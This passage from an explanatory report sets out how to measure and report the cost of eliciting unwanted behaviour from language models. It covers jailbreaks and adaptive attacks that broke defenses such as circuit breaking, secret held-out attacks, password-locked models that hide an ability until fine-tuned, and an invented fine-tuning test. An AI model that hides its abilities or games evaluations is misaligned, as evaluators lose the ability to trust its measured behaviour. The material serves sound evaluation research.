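If developers compete on elicitation cost, they may train their models against the attacks that evaluators use. The measured cost would then rise whether or not the behavior had become harder to bring back. Three of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had used known attacks in training. One of these, circuit breaking, failed on every request in a standard test. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports complete success against a model trained to resist a different attack.

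Such training can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers did become more robust when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, at least against the kinds of attack they searched for. But they advise developers against treating the attacks in their paper as a target. Developers can instead keep some attacks out of training and measure elicitation cost with those, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its secret attack. The test stays informative only as long as the developer doesn't use its results to choose between versions of the model, because after enough rounds of selection, a secret attack shapes the model almost as much as a public one.

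### Behavior without an attacker

Elicitation cost is also a poor measure of how often a behavior appears when nobody is trying to elicit it. A password-locked model may almost never show its hidden ability in normal use, even though one training example can bring it back.

For attackers who can only send prompts, the rate of a behavior in ordinary conversations sets an upper limit on the number of attempts needed to elicit it. If the behavior appears in one of every million ordinary conversations, someone who keeps starting such conversations has an even chance of seeing it after about 693,000. The ordinary rate can also matter more than the number of attempts when a model holds billions of conversations, and measuring fine-tuning steps would not reveal that rate.

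We need the elicitation cost to assess the risk of misuse, because misusers will try to elicit the behavior. To assess the risk that a model misbehaves on its own, we need the rate of misbehavior in realistic use, and perhaps also the rate after harmless updates, since the fragile models that Bakman and colleagues built would misbehave for a customer who meant no harm.

### What a report of elicitation cost must state

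A figure such as "200 steps" is meaningless without the measurement conditions. A report needs to include at least the seven items in the table, along with the date and the judge. The right-hand column describes an invented test of the no-French model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Has the weights, knows the defense, and has 1,000 French questions with answers |
| Unit | Gradient steps, with 8 examples per step |
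| Threshold | French replies to 50 percent of 500 new questions, according to a language detector |
| Largest budget | 5,000 steps per run |
| Settings searched | 5 learning rates, full fine-tuning and LoRA, 3 ways of wording the data, 5 random seeds each |
| Reference models | 20 steps without the intervention; 2,000 steps for a similar model that never learned French |
| Remaining capability | 61 percent on a general test before the attack and 59 percent after it |

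Testing all the settings in this example takes 150 runs. Even if the best run reaches the threshold in 200 steps, an attacker who first has to find its settings may need hundreds of thousands of steps. The report should therefore give both step counts and say whether the evaluator tuned the settings separately for each reference model.

If none of the 150 runs reached 50 percent, the result would be "more than 5,000 steps", along with the highest success rate in any run. Two models whose best runs reached 48 percent and 2 percent would have the same censored cost, but the first would probably need only a slightly better attack to reach 50 percent.
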